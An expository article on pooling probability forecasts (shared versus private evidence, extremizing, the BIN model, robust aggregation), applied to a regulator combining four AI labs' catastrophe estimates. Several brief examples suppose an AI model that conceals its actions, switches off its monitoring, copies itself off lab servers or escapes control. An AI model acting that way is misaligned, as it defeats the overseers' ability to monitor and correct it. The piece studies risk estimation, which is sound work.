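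The crux is whether new evidence should reduce the influence of old evidence. It should when all the evidence measures one quantity, since the weights have to add up to 100%. But when each piece of evidence makes its own contribution to the outcome, or to the log-odds, a new piece takes nothing away from an old one. In both models, the average gives private evidence too little weight relative to shared evidence, by a factor equal to the number of forecasters. According to the summary of Palley and Satopää (2023), *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, the average overemphasizes the common component at the expense of private information.

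Palley and Soll point out that their model covers the probability of a single event as well as quantities, so the choice between it and the log-odds model depends on what the evidence is about. A bank's records of past defaults are evidence about a default rate. As banks pool more records, their estimate of the probability that the next borrower defaults will settle at that rate, not at 0% or 100%. Evidence that a particular borrower has just lost her job bears on the outcome itself. AI labs presumably have both kinds of evidence. Counts of how often similar models misbehave in tests are like the default records, and pooling them gives a better estimate of a rate. A finding that this particular model conceals what it is doing is like the news about the job. The log-odds decomposition fits such findings much better than it fits counts, because two labs' counts reflect the same underlying rate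 and so are not independent given the outcome.

*Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) states that a simple average is optimal when forecasters draw on independent and identical sources. This seems to contradict the case of the two-headed coin, where the right pooled answer for two separate flips was 4/5, not the average, 2/3. The difference between the models explains why. The coin's observers had no flips in common, but they did share a prior, and each report contains it. In the formula for weights, Palley's case is m = 0, where forecasters have no common information of any kind, so the average overweights nothing. That can be a fair description of several thermometer readings, but probabilities of a catastrophe always start from some prior.

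### Overweighting shared evidence on purpose

Counting shared evidence more than once is sometimes justified. Someone who has only the experts' reports can't give more weight to each expert's private evidence without also giving more weight to the evidence they share, and Satopää shows that some overweighting of the shared evidence is worth accepting.

Suppose that half of each expert's information in the intern example is common to both. The plain average weights each report by 1/2, but the best fixed weight is 2/3. This counts the common prediction 4/3 times, which is too much, but it raises the weight on each private prediction from 1/2 to 2/3. The mean squared error relative to the ideal sum of all three predictions falls by a third. The total weight of 4/3 is also the γ of the Gaussian model for two forecasters who overlap by 50%, so that model's recommendation to extremize a little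 at high overlap is the same compromise. Anyone who knows the common-evidence estimate doesn't need the compromise, because they can weight the private evidence fully without double counting.

Satopää also proves a more general result about means, a class that includes ordinary averages, medians, trimmed means and averages of log-odds. A strict mean is an aggregator that always lands strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree. If the forecasters are calibrated and have finite information, no strict mean uses all the information in their forecasts. For the four labs, a strict mean could not give the right answer of 7.6%, because that was above the highest report.

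The theorem allows the mean to be exactly right in some cases and nearly right in others. In one of Satopää's examples, someone rolls a die and two people estimate the chance of an even number. One learns only whether the roll was a 1, and the other learns only whether it was a 6. If it was neither, they report 3/5 and 2/5, and the right pooled answer is their average, 1/2. Under the theorem, the average cannot be right on every roll. When the roll is a 6, for example, one person correctly reports 100%, and the average is too low. When nearly all evidence is common, the loss from averaging can be very small. At a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, 787 people looked at the same ox and guessed its weight. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Satopää attributes this to the guessers having roughly the same information, which left little private evidence for the average to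 underweight.

### Evidence the labs share and the regulator has not seen

The regulator may know the prior but not the evidence that moved all the labs away from it. Lichtendahl and colleagues address this case with a Bayesian ensemble, their term for a pooled estimate derived by Bayes' rule from an explicit account of what each expert saw.

Their simplest version concerns loans. The prior behaves like a record of α defaults among α + β earlier loans, so its probability is p₀ = α/(α+β). Expert i then sees nᵢ further loans and reports pᵢ. If the experts see entirely different loans, N in total, the correct pooled estimate is

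$$\hat p=\Bigl(1-\sum_i w_i\Bigr)p_0+\sum_i w_i\,p_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\alpha+\beta+n_i}{\alpha+\beta+N}$$

With two or more experts, the weights wᵢ add up to more than 1, so the prior gets a negative weight, which removes its extra copies.

For example, suppose the prior is 1%, with the weight of 100 loans, and four banks each see 100 different loans with 9 defaults. Each bank reports 10 in 200, or 5%. The weights are 0.4 each, 1.6 in total, so the pooled estimate is 1.6 × 5% − 0.6 × 1% = 7.4%. That matches a direct count of 37 defaults in 500 loans. Pooling has increased the distance from the prior by a factor of 1.6, measured in probability rather than log-odds. If each bank had seen 10,000 loans, the factor would be only 1.01, because the prior would hardly influence their reports. With one loan each, it would be nearly 4. Experts who each have a lot of evidence about a rate therefore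 need little extremizing, even when none of their evidence overlaps.

The answer changes when the experts share a loan that the pooler hasn't seen. In another of their examples, the prior is 1/2 and counts as much as two observed loans. Two experts each see one private loan and one shared loan. An expert reports 3/4 if both her loans defaulted, 1/2 if one did, and 1/4 if neither did. The first expert reports 3/4, so the pooler knows that the shared loan defaulted. The second expert must then report 3/4 or 1/2.

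| Second expert's report | Average | Correct answer, one loan shared | Correct answer, all loans separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| 1/2 | 62.5% | 60% | 67% |

Sharing makes the push smaller in the upper row and reverses it in the lower row. In the lower row, the experts have seen three loans between them, of which two defaulted, and the correct estimate is 60%. The average of 62.5% is further from the prior, so the pooler should anti-extremize. The average is too high because the shared default went into both reports, while the one loan that didn't default went into only one.

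Usually she can't identify the shared evidence from the reports. If both experts say 1/2, the shared loan may have defaulted while the private ones didn't, in which case the right answer is 40%. Or the private loans may have defaulted while the shared one didn't, in which case it is 60%. These cases are equally likely, so she should say 50%. The general formula follows the same steps. For each value the shared evidence might have, she removes the k−1 surplus copies of the prior and the k−1 surplus copies of that evidence, and computes the resulting probability. She then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how likely that value is given the reports.

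Lichtendahl and colleagues find that as experts share more of a fixed amount of evidence, the pooled estimate should be pushed less far from the baseline, and anti-extremizing is correct for a wider range of reports. They explain this by sample size. Two experts who have each seen two loans have seen four between them if there is no overlap but three if they have one loan in common, and a smaller sample supports less confidence.

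The log-odds decomposition implies that anti-extremizing towards the prior is correct when the shared evidence and the sum of the labs' private evidence point in opposite directions, as long as the shared evidence is strong enough to decide which side of the prior the average falls on. The version of the four-lab example with reassuring internal results meets this condition. Real labs could easily meet it too, if the published literature is alarming and each lab's own tests are mildly reassuring. The regulator could then weigh all four labs' reassuring results against the literature, while each lab could weigh only its own.

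When neither the direction nor the size of the shared evidence is known, Lichtendahl and colleagues' model for interchangeable experts pushes the pooled estimate away from the prior by a factor that depends on how correlated the experts' information is. Apart from some scale terms, this factor is the γ of the Gaussian model, with that correlation in place of the overlap. For the labs' estimates of 2%, 5%, 5% and 10%, applying γ to log-odds with a prior of 1% gives 5.4% at 90% overlap and 11.6% at 50%. The Gaussian model, with its prior of 50%, gave 3.4% and 0.11% for the same estimates. At 50% overlap, the two priors give answers that differ by a factor of about a hundred.

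On real data the choice of baseline has mattered much less. Lichtendahl and colleagues pooled the forecasts of three machine-learning models on about a million home loans, 8.5% of which defaulted, and on 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were bad buys. On the loans, their ensemble, which includes a term for the base rate, had an average log score of 0.2327, where lower is better. The plain average scored 0.2347, and the log-odds formula that ignores the base rate scored 0.2329, so including the base rate barely improved the score. The gap was about as small on the cars. With so many known outcomes, one can tune the extremizing factor until it does little harm from any baseline, but a regulator has no outcomes to tune it on, so these results should probably give her little reassurance.

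The ensemble moved the average away from the base rate in about 80% of cases in both datasets, and anti-extremized it, moving it towards the base rate, in the rest. The published version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022), uses several datasets, and the share of anti-extremized cases ranges from 18% to 73%. Anti-extremizing was much more common when the forecasts bracketed the base rate, with some above it and others below, and Lichtendahl and colleagues suggest bracketing as a sign that a pooler should consider anti-extremizing. For the labs, this sign could fail where it matters most, because strong shared evidence moves every lab to the same side of the prior. In the case where the right answer was 3.2%, all four reports were between 3.9% and 6.3%, well above the prior of 1%, and the average still needed to move back towards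 the prior.

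## Whether disagreement over the same evidence is information or noise

In most of the models so far, forecasters disagree only because they have used different evidence. But suppose four labs have read the same papers and test results and still put the risk at 2%, 5%, 5% and 10%. There may be a case for extremizing their average if each lab noticed something the others missed. If they all made random errors in judging the material, though, extremizing only makes the errors bigger.

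### Different readings or random errors

Two forecasters can draw different information from the same source. Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, call a prediction an interpreted signal when it comes from the forecaster's own way of reading the facts. Satopää and colleagues, in their paper on information diversity, give the example of two forecasters who follow the same campaign speech. One concentrates on the content and the other on the audience, so they give the candidate different chances of winning. Labs could likewise read the same report on a new AI model differently, with one studying the model's scores on capability tests and another its behaviour in transcripts. Evidence in the report that only one lab used would then count as private.

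The older explanation is measurement error. The shared evidence supports some log-odds θ (theta), which an ideal reader would report, and each lab misses it by a random amount:

$$L_i = \theta + e_i$$

If the errors eᵢ are independent and average zero, the mean of the reports is a good estimate of θ, and the reports contain no further information to extract. Multiplying the mean's distance from a baseline by d also multiplies its error by d.

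Suppose a model is dangerous if it can switch off its monitoring or if it can copy itself out of the lab's servers. Each ability has a 50% chance of being present, independently of the other. One lab checks only for the first ability and another only for the second, and each calls the model dangerous if it finds the ability it checked for. Each lab is right 75% of the time, and they are never both wrong. When they disagree, the model is certainly dangerous, because one of them has found an ability. Suppose instead that both labs run the same test for danger, which gives the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time. They are both wrong in one case out of 16, and when they disagree, their results cancel out and the probability that the model is dangerous stays at its prior of 75%.

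Hong and Page prove that independent interpreted signals are negatively correlated in their correctness, meaning that one forecaster is more likely to be right when the other is wrong. Signals generated by a random process, like the faulty test results, can be right or wrong independently of each other. Adding up log-odds, as with separate coin flips, assumes that the signals are independent given the outcome. Hong and Page find that assumption reasonable for generated signals but unlikely for interpreted ones. So even if the labs' disagreement does reflect different readings, extremizing with a fixed d won't necessarily combine them correctly.

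The four labs' average log-odds correspond to a probability of 4.8%. If the prior was 1% and each lab used a separate part of the evidence, with the parts adding up like independent coin flips, the right extremizing factor is 4 and the pooled estimate is 86%. If the labs only made random errors, the estimate stays at 4.8% or falls slightly, because an average far above the prior is probably that high partly by chance. If evidence in such cases typically moves the log-odds by about 1, and the labs' errors are as large as the spread of their estimates suggests, the best estimate is 4.0%.

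Satopää and colleagues find the error explanation implausible because it relies on a "true" probability that forecasters observe with noise, and because it assumes they all apply the same procedure to the same data while making many small mistakes. The first objection seems avoidable, since θ can stand for what the evidence supports. The second is persuasive for thousands of volunteers with different backgrounds, but much less so for rival labs that read the same literature and run similar evaluations.

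Labs may also have different theories of how a catastrophe would happen. In their later paper on estimating overlap, Satopää and colleagues note that one could represent such differences by giving each forecaster a separate probability model, but that eliciting the details is hardly possible. A theory that captures a danger the other labs overlook adds information. If the theory is mistaken, the lab's deviation is an error that will probably recur on every similar question.

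### How to tell them apart

When forecasts vary widely, the method for estimating overlap treats the variation in a forecaster's answers as a sign of knowledge, while the usual error models treat it as noise. Checking the forecasts against outcomes can distinguish the two, because only variation that comes from information correlates with what happens.

Without known outcomes, only extreme disagreement can help distinguish information from noise. When one forecaster says 99% and another says 1%, the outcome will surprise one of them. A calibrated forecaster can be this surprised in at most 1% of cases, so two calibrated forecasters can disagree this much in at most 2%, however different their evidence is. A pair who do so more often must be making errors. Different evidence could easily produce estimates that range from 2% to 10%, but random error could produce them just as easily.

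A regulator could learn more by letting the labs compare their reasons. If they used different parts of the evidence, each lab should add the others' reasons to its own, and all four could end up above 10% or below 2%. If they made random errors, they should settle in the middle. Settling in the middle is weaker evidence of random error, though, because groups also converge out of conformity.

People who receive identical material seem to use it differently. Satopää and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from the same photographs. They estimated how much information the guesses shared and found some diversity, though much less than among the tournament forecasters. With more than 10 guessers, their method of combining information was more accurate than the mean or the median. With 10, it was less accurate, apparently because so few guesses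 gave a poor estimate of the prior. The guesses were also noisy. Some were above 1,000 pounds, and limiting the influence of extreme guesses generally improved every method. The experiment therefore supports the view that disagreement is partly information and partly noise, but the information only became useful with more forecasters than there are frontier labs.

### The bias-information-noise model

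*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents the BIN model, a way to measure the mixture of information and noise in forecasters' disagreement. In its introductory example, a researcher flips a fair coin twice while forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%.

A forecaster estimating the chance that two fair coin flips both land heads says 50% if she learns that the first landed heads and 0% if it landed tails. Her forecasts vary, but all of the variation follows the outcome, so it is information. A second forecaster also sees the first flip but believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so he says 60% or 0%. His forecasts average 30% instead of 25%, and the difference is bias.

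Another forecaster hears the results of two flips without realising that one was of an unrelated coin. He says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. His forecasts average 25%, so he has no bias. Their variance is 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625, the same as for the woman who saw one relevant flip, so the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

For real forecasts, the BIN model uses the probit scale and an imaginary total of all the relevant evidence, as in the Gaussian model. Each forecaster has her own total, Zᵢ, which may include irrelevant material. With Z* for the true total, scaled to have a variance of 1, the components are

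$$\text{bias}=E[Z_i]-E[Z^*],\quad \text{information}=\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z^*),\quad \text{noise}=\mathrm{Var}(Z_i)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i,Z^*)$$

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is omniscience. Noise has no upper limit, and a value of 1 means a forecaster takes in as much irrelevant material as there is relevant material in the world. The model requires the assumption that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew would correct for both, and their forecasts would look like those of a calibrated person with less information.

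Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question's outcome in the tournament that Tetlock's team won. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. In one analysis, they compared untrained people working alone with superforecasters.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
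|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The superforecasters knew nearly twice as much, but the difference in noise was larger and accounted for about half of the difference in accuracy. For the less skilled group in each comparison, removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by roughly 50%, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each have cut it by about 25%. Even a training course that the organisers designed to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise. The noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out, but Satopää and colleagues consider this implausible because the model recovered the right components from simulated data and from an experiment in which they manipulated each one.

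Four labs judging one unprecedented event can't supply enough data for such a decomposition. Each comparison in the tournament used between 87 and 191 questions with known outcomes, and the typical question had more than 50 forecasters in each group. In a simulation with 75 forecasters per group, the estimates were still imprecise after 10 questions and settled near the true values only as the number of questions approached 200. The labs have no resolved catastrophe questions. Measuring the information component requires outcomes, because it is a covariance with them, and measuring bias requires the rate at which events of that kind occur. Satopää and colleagues describe separating noise from bias in forecasts of a single event as "difficult, arguably impossible".

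The regulator could apply the model to the labs' answers on questions that will resolve soon. But their answers about catastrophe are probably noisier, because the labs have never had feedback to correct their judgement of it.

### How pooling gains accuracy

The same team later used the model to find out why pooling works. *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) applied a range of pooling methods to the tournament forecasts and divided each method's gain among the three components. Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals improved their Brier score by a net 0.05. Lower noise improved it by 0.07, while more bias and less information worsened it by 0.02. Averaging probit scores avoided nearly all of that loss, but its gain still came only from lower noise.

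Some methods did extract dispersed information. Prediction markets, in which participants bet on the outcome, improved all three components and gained the most of any method that doesn't need past results. An aggregator from *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* is closer to what a regulator could use, because it needs only a common prior and one forecast from each person. It treats disagreement too wide to come from information alone as noise, and weighs the possible ways of dividing the rest. It beat simple averaging by around 20% on the Brier score over the whole tournament.

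That result probably doesn't carry over to a handful of labs. With five forecasters, Satopää and colleagues found the aggregator only about as good as the average of the probit scores. They also varied how many members of a ten-person crowd came from the same team. When nearly all came from one team, the aggregator did worse than the probit average, because teammates had already shared what they knew and their remaining disagreement was mostly noise. The aggregator treated some of that noise as information and extremized the forecast because of it. With fewer than 20 forecasters and a lot of noise, it can also pull the average back towards the prior, as in the calculation that gave 4.0%.

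The superforecasters are probably the best comparison for the labs, because they are skilled and share much of their information. No method was significantly better than averaging their forecasts, except shortly before the outcome, when methods trained on past results had an advantage. Satopää and colleagues conclude that most if not all of the superforecasters' disagreement was noise. They also found that, long before an outcome, pooling methods gained more from correcting bias than from combining information, because forecasters are "roughly equally ignorant about far-off futures". Both findings suggest that when labs have read the same things, the regulator should treat their differences as noise unless the labs can identify the different evidence each used.

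She can also make averaging more appropriate by changing how the labs produce their estimates. Satopää and colleagues cite an electronics company that had a team collect information from all its departments into one file, then asked each department to base its demand forecast on that file. They also recommend a noise audit, in which forecasters break their judgement into parts and assess each separately. Two labs might then discover that they agree about a model's abilities but started from different base rates. If one base rate was a mistake, the lab can correct it, and the regulator no longer has to guess what the disagreement meant.

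### Adjustments that need no private evidence

Even if the labs hold no private evidence, their pooled estimate may need adjusting, partly because probabilities can't go below zero. A lab that should say 2% can err upwards by as much as 98 points but downwards by only two, so random errors raise the average probability. Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremizing, this effect and partial ignorance.

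Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 2%, and three labs judge it with errors of −1.5, 0 and +1.5 in log-odds. They report about 0.5%, 2% and 8.4%. The average of these probabilities is 3.6%, nearly double the right answer, while the median and the average log-odds both give 2%. Extremizing the 3.6% away from 50% with d = 1.18 would bring it back to 2%. The average log-odds needs no such correction, and applying the same factor to it would produce 1%.

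Baron and colleagues say this compression doesn't affect the median or, "arguably", the mean of the log-odds. Errors that are symmetric in log-odds cancel out in that mean, but a lab that rounds every tiny risk up to 1% errs only upward, so the qualification is sensible. Baron and colleagues also suggest using the median to separate their two reasons for extremizing. If medians are still too close to 50%, compression is not the cause. For the four labs at 2%, 5%, 5% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%, the median is 5% and the average log-odds give 4.8%, so compression makes little difference.

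Forecasters can also be systematically under- or overconfident. The remedy for that is recalibration, which adjusts forecasts to match how often events actually happen. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, describe a standard version that is linear in log-odds:

$$\hat L = a + c\,\bar L$$

The slope c stretches or shrinks all the estimates, and the intercept a moves them all in one direction. If events that the labs put at 10% had happened 4% of the time, and those at 90% had happened 96% of the time, the labs would be underconfident. The slope would be about 1.45, which would lower their average from 4.8% to 1.3%. If the true frequencies had been 20% and 80%, the labs would be overconfident, and the correction would raise the same average to 13%.

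Extremizing from a baseline b uses the same line as recalibration, with c = d and a = (1 − d)b, so the two adjustments are easy to confuse. Recalibration makes as much sense for one lab as for four, and adding another equally underconfident lab wouldn't justify a larger adjustment. Extremizing to account for private evidence makes no sense with only one lab, and the adjustment grows as labs with separate evidence join the pool. A factor that worked well on past forecasts may be both correcting underconfidence and accounting for private evidence. *Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions*, for example, reports that its aggregator's advantage came almost entirely from better calibration.

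Random error can make a forecaster overconfident. The man who mistook an unrelated coin for a relevant one says 100% whenever he hears two heads, but he is right only half the time. The BIN model therefore classes over- and underconfidence as noise and uses "bias" only for estimates that are systematically too high or too low. Averaging several noisy forecasters cancels out much of this overconfidence if their errors are independent.

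Pooling estimates from more labs doesn't remove a bias they all share. If they all put the odds at half the correct value, 4.8% should become 9.1%, and if they all put the odds at double, it should become 2.4%. We can't tell from the labs' agreement which correction to make. Peker and Wilkening cite strong evidence that people overestimate the chances of rare events, and most groups in the tournament overestimated the chance of change. Both findings suggest moving a catastrophe estimate down, but the labs' commercial interest in low estimates suggests moving it up. Extremizing away from 50% would lower the estimate, which would make the error worse if the labs were already too optimistic.

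The regulator would need a record of past forecasts with known outcomes to estimate the slope and the intercept. Satopää and colleagues had such a record for the tournament, and recalibration alone performed about as well as more complicated methods that also favoured recent forecasts and accurate forecasters. But in the most complicated method, recalibration sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, perhaps because it treated irrelevant variation as information.

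## Choosing a factor when the overlap is unknown

The right extremizing factor for four labs depends on how much evidence they share, and a regulator who has only their four reports can't estimate that. Economists and computer scientists study this problem under the name robust aggregation. Their approach compares pooling rules without guessing the overlap. For each rule, one considers all the patterns of evidence that could lie behind the reports and finds the one under which the rule would perform worst. One then picks the rule with the best worst-case performance.

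*My PhD thesis algorithmic Bayesian epistemology* (Neyman 2024) gives an example in which Alice puts the chance of rain at 60% and Bob puts it at 70%. The right estimate is 60% if Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, and 70% if the reverse is true. It is 78% if they both started from 50% and their evidence is independent given whether it rains. When we don't know which case holds, a robust rule has to give one number for all three.

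### The worst case with two experts

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) judges a pooling rule by its regret, which is how much its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who has all the experts' evidence and knows how it fits together. The paper takes the worst case over the patterns of evidence it allows. If it allows every pattern, the lowest possible regret for two experts is 0.25, and a rule that ignores both experts and always answers 50% achieves it.

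The cause is a pattern called XOR, short for "exclusive or". Two people each watch a separate flip of a fair coin, and the event happens if the flips differ. One flip gives no information about the event, so both people always report 50%. Someone who saw both flips would know whether the event happens.

Ruling out such patterns allows much lower regret. If one expert knows everything the other does and more, but the pooler doesn't know which one, the best rule has a regret of 0.0225. If the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome, a simple rule from Arieli and colleagues has a regret of 0.0260, and no rule can get below 0.0225. Plain averaging has a regret of 0.0625 in both settings.

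One simple rule uses the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior. It adds the two forecasts' log-odds, then subtracts the prior's log-odds once because both forecasts include it. The rule never extremizes when the labs agree exactly. If both say 5%, the guessed prior is also 5%, so the reports seem to contain no evidence and the pooled estimate stays at 5%. If they say 2% and 10%, the guessed prior is 6% and the pooled estimate is 3.4%.

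Arieli and colleagues prove that when the prior is unknown, the lowest achievable regret rises back towards 0.25 as the number of experts with independent evidence grows. For example, if a hundred labs all estimate 5% from separate evidence, a catastrophe is almost certain given a prior of 1% and almost impossible given a prior of 20%.

Regret in squared error is also a poor guide for small risks. If the right answer is 7.6%, a rule that returns 0% has a regret of only 0.0058, far below the 0.0225 that counts as the best achievable. A rule with an excellent regret guarantee could therefore still give a regulator an estimate of zero for a risk of one in thirteen.

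### Findings that only matter together

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, allow any number of experts and nearly any pattern of overlap. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that another expert's signal adds less the more signals one already has, which excludes cases like XOR.

The obvious assumption of diminishing returns is too weak. It requires only that the reduction in expected squared error from one more signal never grows as one learns the others. A counterexample uses a scheme from cryptography for splitting a secret. Someone draws a random number r between 1 and the number of experts and announces it. Any r experts together can work out the answer, but any smaller group knows nothing about it. Averaged over the draws of r, each extra expert reduces the expected error by the same amount, so returns never increase. But unless r is 1, every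 expert reports the prior, and the pooler learns nothing.

Their stronger condition, projective substitutes, requires that one group of experts get no worse at predicting another group's belief, measured by expected squared error, when both groups learn a further expert's signal. XOR fails this test. At the start, each person knows that the other believes 50%, so the error is zero. If both then learn the first person's flip, the second person knows the answer while the first still believes 50%, and the first person's error in predicting the second's belief rises to 0.25. Neyman proves in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that evidence always passes if it simply adds up, however the experts share the pieces.

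Evidence about AI risk may well violate the assumption of diminishing returns. A comment on *My PhD thesis algorithmic Bayesian epistemology* describes two people who both put the chance that AI causes human extinction near zero. Alice thinks AI can't become powerful enough, but would kill everyone if it did. Bob thinks AI will very likely become that powerful, but would be morally good. If Alice is right about its motives and Bob is right about its power, the risk is high, though any reasonable pooling rule would put it near zero. Neyman agrees that their information may be complementary, which the assumption rules out.

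A similar problem can arise between labs. Suppose a catastrophe will happen if and only if a model is both able and inclined to escape control, and each condition has an independent 10% chance of holding. The prior is then 1%. One lab discovers that the model is able to escape and reports 10%, while another discovers that it is inclined to and also reports 10%. Someone with both findings would be certain of a catastrophe, but combining the reports as if they were conditionally independent given the outcome yields only 55%.

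The returns to evidence increase in this example. Learning whether the first condition holds reduces the expected squared error by 0.0009, and then learning about the second reduces it by 0.009, ten times as much. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, the second finding would reduce the error by only 1.1 times as much as the first. The assumption therefore fails worst for unlikely combinations, and most people think an AI catastrophe would be one. This matters less if every lab tests for both ability and inclination, because each lab then combines the two findings before it reports. When labs specialise, the regulator needs to see the findings themselves, because the percentages may not show how they fit together.

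### The factor and its guarantee

Neyman and Roughgarden score a pooling rule by its approximation ratio. Knowing all the experts' signals would give a smaller expected squared error than knowing only the prior, and the ratio is the share of that improvement the rule achieves. A rule scores 1 if it matches full information, 0 if it does only as well as the prior, and below 0 if it does worse.

For k experts who meet the condition, they prove a guarantee for pushing the average away from a known prior by the factor

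$$d=\frac{k\left(\sqrt{3k^2-3k+1}-2\right)}{k^2-k-1}$$

The factor rises with the number of experts, but only to a limit of √3, or about 1.73. The table lists the factor alongside the approximation ratio that each method guarantees.

| Experts | Factor d | One expert at random | Plain average | Average pushed by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.488 |
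| 5 | 1.53 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |

In the leading example, three models forecast US economic growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their average is 1.33%, and the historical average is 3%. The factor for three forecasts is 1.42, which moves the pooled forecast from 1.33% to 0.64%, further below the historical average.

The improvement over averaging depends on knowing the prior. Without it, no rule can guarantee more than 0.360 for five experts, so the plain average, at 0.336, is close to the best available. To prove this limit, Neyman and Roughgarden give each of k experts a separate number drawn from a bell curve centred on μ and ask her to estimate the sum of all the numbers. Each expert reports her own number plus k−1 copies of μ, her best guess for each number she hasn't seen. A pooler who knows μ can add up the reports and subtract the extra copies to recover the sum exactly, but without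 μ, no rule does better in the worst case than averaging the reports.

For two experts who meet the condition, no rule can guarantee more than 0.760, even with a known prior. For larger groups, Neyman and Roughgarden leave open whether a more elaborate rule would do better than extremizing by a constant factor. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* calls such worst-case results "quite pessimistic" and tries to avoid them by letting the pooler ask the experts extra questions.

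### Why no fixed factor serves both extremes

The factor levels off because it has to work in two opposite cases. Suppose four experts forecast the sum of four numbers, with a prior of zero. If each expert sees a different number, their average forecast is a quarter of the sum, and the right factor is 4. If all four numbers are the same, every expert knows the sum, and the right factor is 1.

With k experts, extremizing by a factor of d gives an approximation ratio of 1 − (k−d)²/k² in the first case and 1 − (1−d)² in the second, where the signals are identical. Setting d = 2k/(k+1) maximizes the lower of the two ratios and makes both equal to 4k/(k+1)². For four experts, that factor is 1.6 and the ratio is 0.64, and no constant factor can guarantee a higher one. With identical signals, a factor of 4 would give a ratio of −8, which is far worse than ignoring the experts and reporting the prior.

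Knowing the overlap doesn't remove this limit. In an example from Neyman's thesis, each expert sees one number shared by all the experts and one private number, and the two are equally variable. The best factor is again 2k/(k+1), and the ratio is again 4k/(k+1)², even if the pooler knows this setup exactly, because each report mixes the shared number with a private one.

That arrangement has a 50% overlap, and its best factor is the γ of the Gaussian model. The next table gives the best factor for four labs at other overlaps, again with one shared part and one private part for each lab.

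| Overlap λ | Best factor | Ratio at d = 1 | Ratio at d = 1.48 | Ratio at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.80 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.72 | −5.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −8.0 |

The factor of 1.48 never does badly, which is its purpose. But above an overlap of about 74%, the plain average does better.

### Why the factor does not transfer directly to labs

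The theorem doesn't justify a regulator applying a factor of 1.48 to the log-odds of catastrophe estimates from four labs, although that factor has done well when applied to log-odds on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

Neyman and Roughgarden proved their result for real-valued quantities such as growth rates, pushing the average on the quantity's own scale. One can treat a probability this way because it is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with the published study, the four labs share a prior of 1%, report 6.3%, 5.2%, 4.8% and 3.9%, and should arrive at 7.6%. Pushing their average probability away from 1% by a factor of 1.48 gives 7.0%. Pushing their average log-odds by the same factor gives 10.5%, but the theorem doesn't cover that calculation. Pushing probabilities directly can also produce impossible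 values. With a prior of 1%, an average of 70% would become 103%.

The theorem's factor also doesn't depend on what the regulator knows about the labs. By the γ formula, 1.48 is the best factor for an overlap of about 56%. If she has good reason to think the overlap is nearer 90%, using 1.48 to guard against the possibility that the labs' evidence is entirely separate makes her estimate worse. She also has to know the prior, which for an unprecedented step in AI development may be as uncertain as the overlap.

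### What close agreement reveals

Neyman suspects that a better rule would extremize less when the forecasts are close together, because forecasters who agree probably share more information. If this is right, the regulator could learn something about the overlap from the reports.

It works well when private evidence would have scattered the reports. In the example with the published study, the labs' log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.21. If their private evidence varies like a bell curve, a spread this small is about 26 times as likely when that evidence typically moves a lab's log-odds by 0.2 as when it typically moves them by 1. The regulator can infer that the labs hold little private evidence, and therefore that most of the distance from the prior to their average comes from something they share. The right factor from the prior in that example was indeed only 1.27, even though the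 private evidence was fully independent.

Agreement is much weaker evidence of overlap when separate observations tend to produce identical reports. Suppose five people each see a coin land heads and report a 2/3 chance that it is two-headed. They may have watched one flip together or five separate flips, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Averaged over both kinds of coin, a single flip comes up heads 75% of the time, and five separate flips all come up heads 52% of the time. The agreement therefore favours the shared flip by only 1.45 to 1. The right pooled answer is 79%, well above the 2/3 that all five reported.

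Labs that agree may have relied on the same paper, or may each have run a standard test that gave the same warning. They might also have adjusted their figures towards one another's published numbers, which would narrow the spread without adding evidence. So the regulator should ask how far apart the estimates would have been if the labs had relied on separate evidence. If they would have been far apart, close agreement is a good reason to extremize less.

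### Recent work on unknown priors and calibrated forecasts

In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) propose a rule that needs no prior. It multiplies each of two experts' log-odds by a fixed weight and adds the results. Weights of 1 would be too large because they would count the prior twice.

The best weight is about 0.517 if complete evidence would settle the outcome, and 0.585 if it might still leave an unknown amount of chance. Using these weights is the same as multiplying the average log-odds by 1.03 and 1.17, which pushes the estimate away from 50% because the rule has no other baseline. The regrets are 0.0226 and 0.0255, both close to the theoretical minimum.

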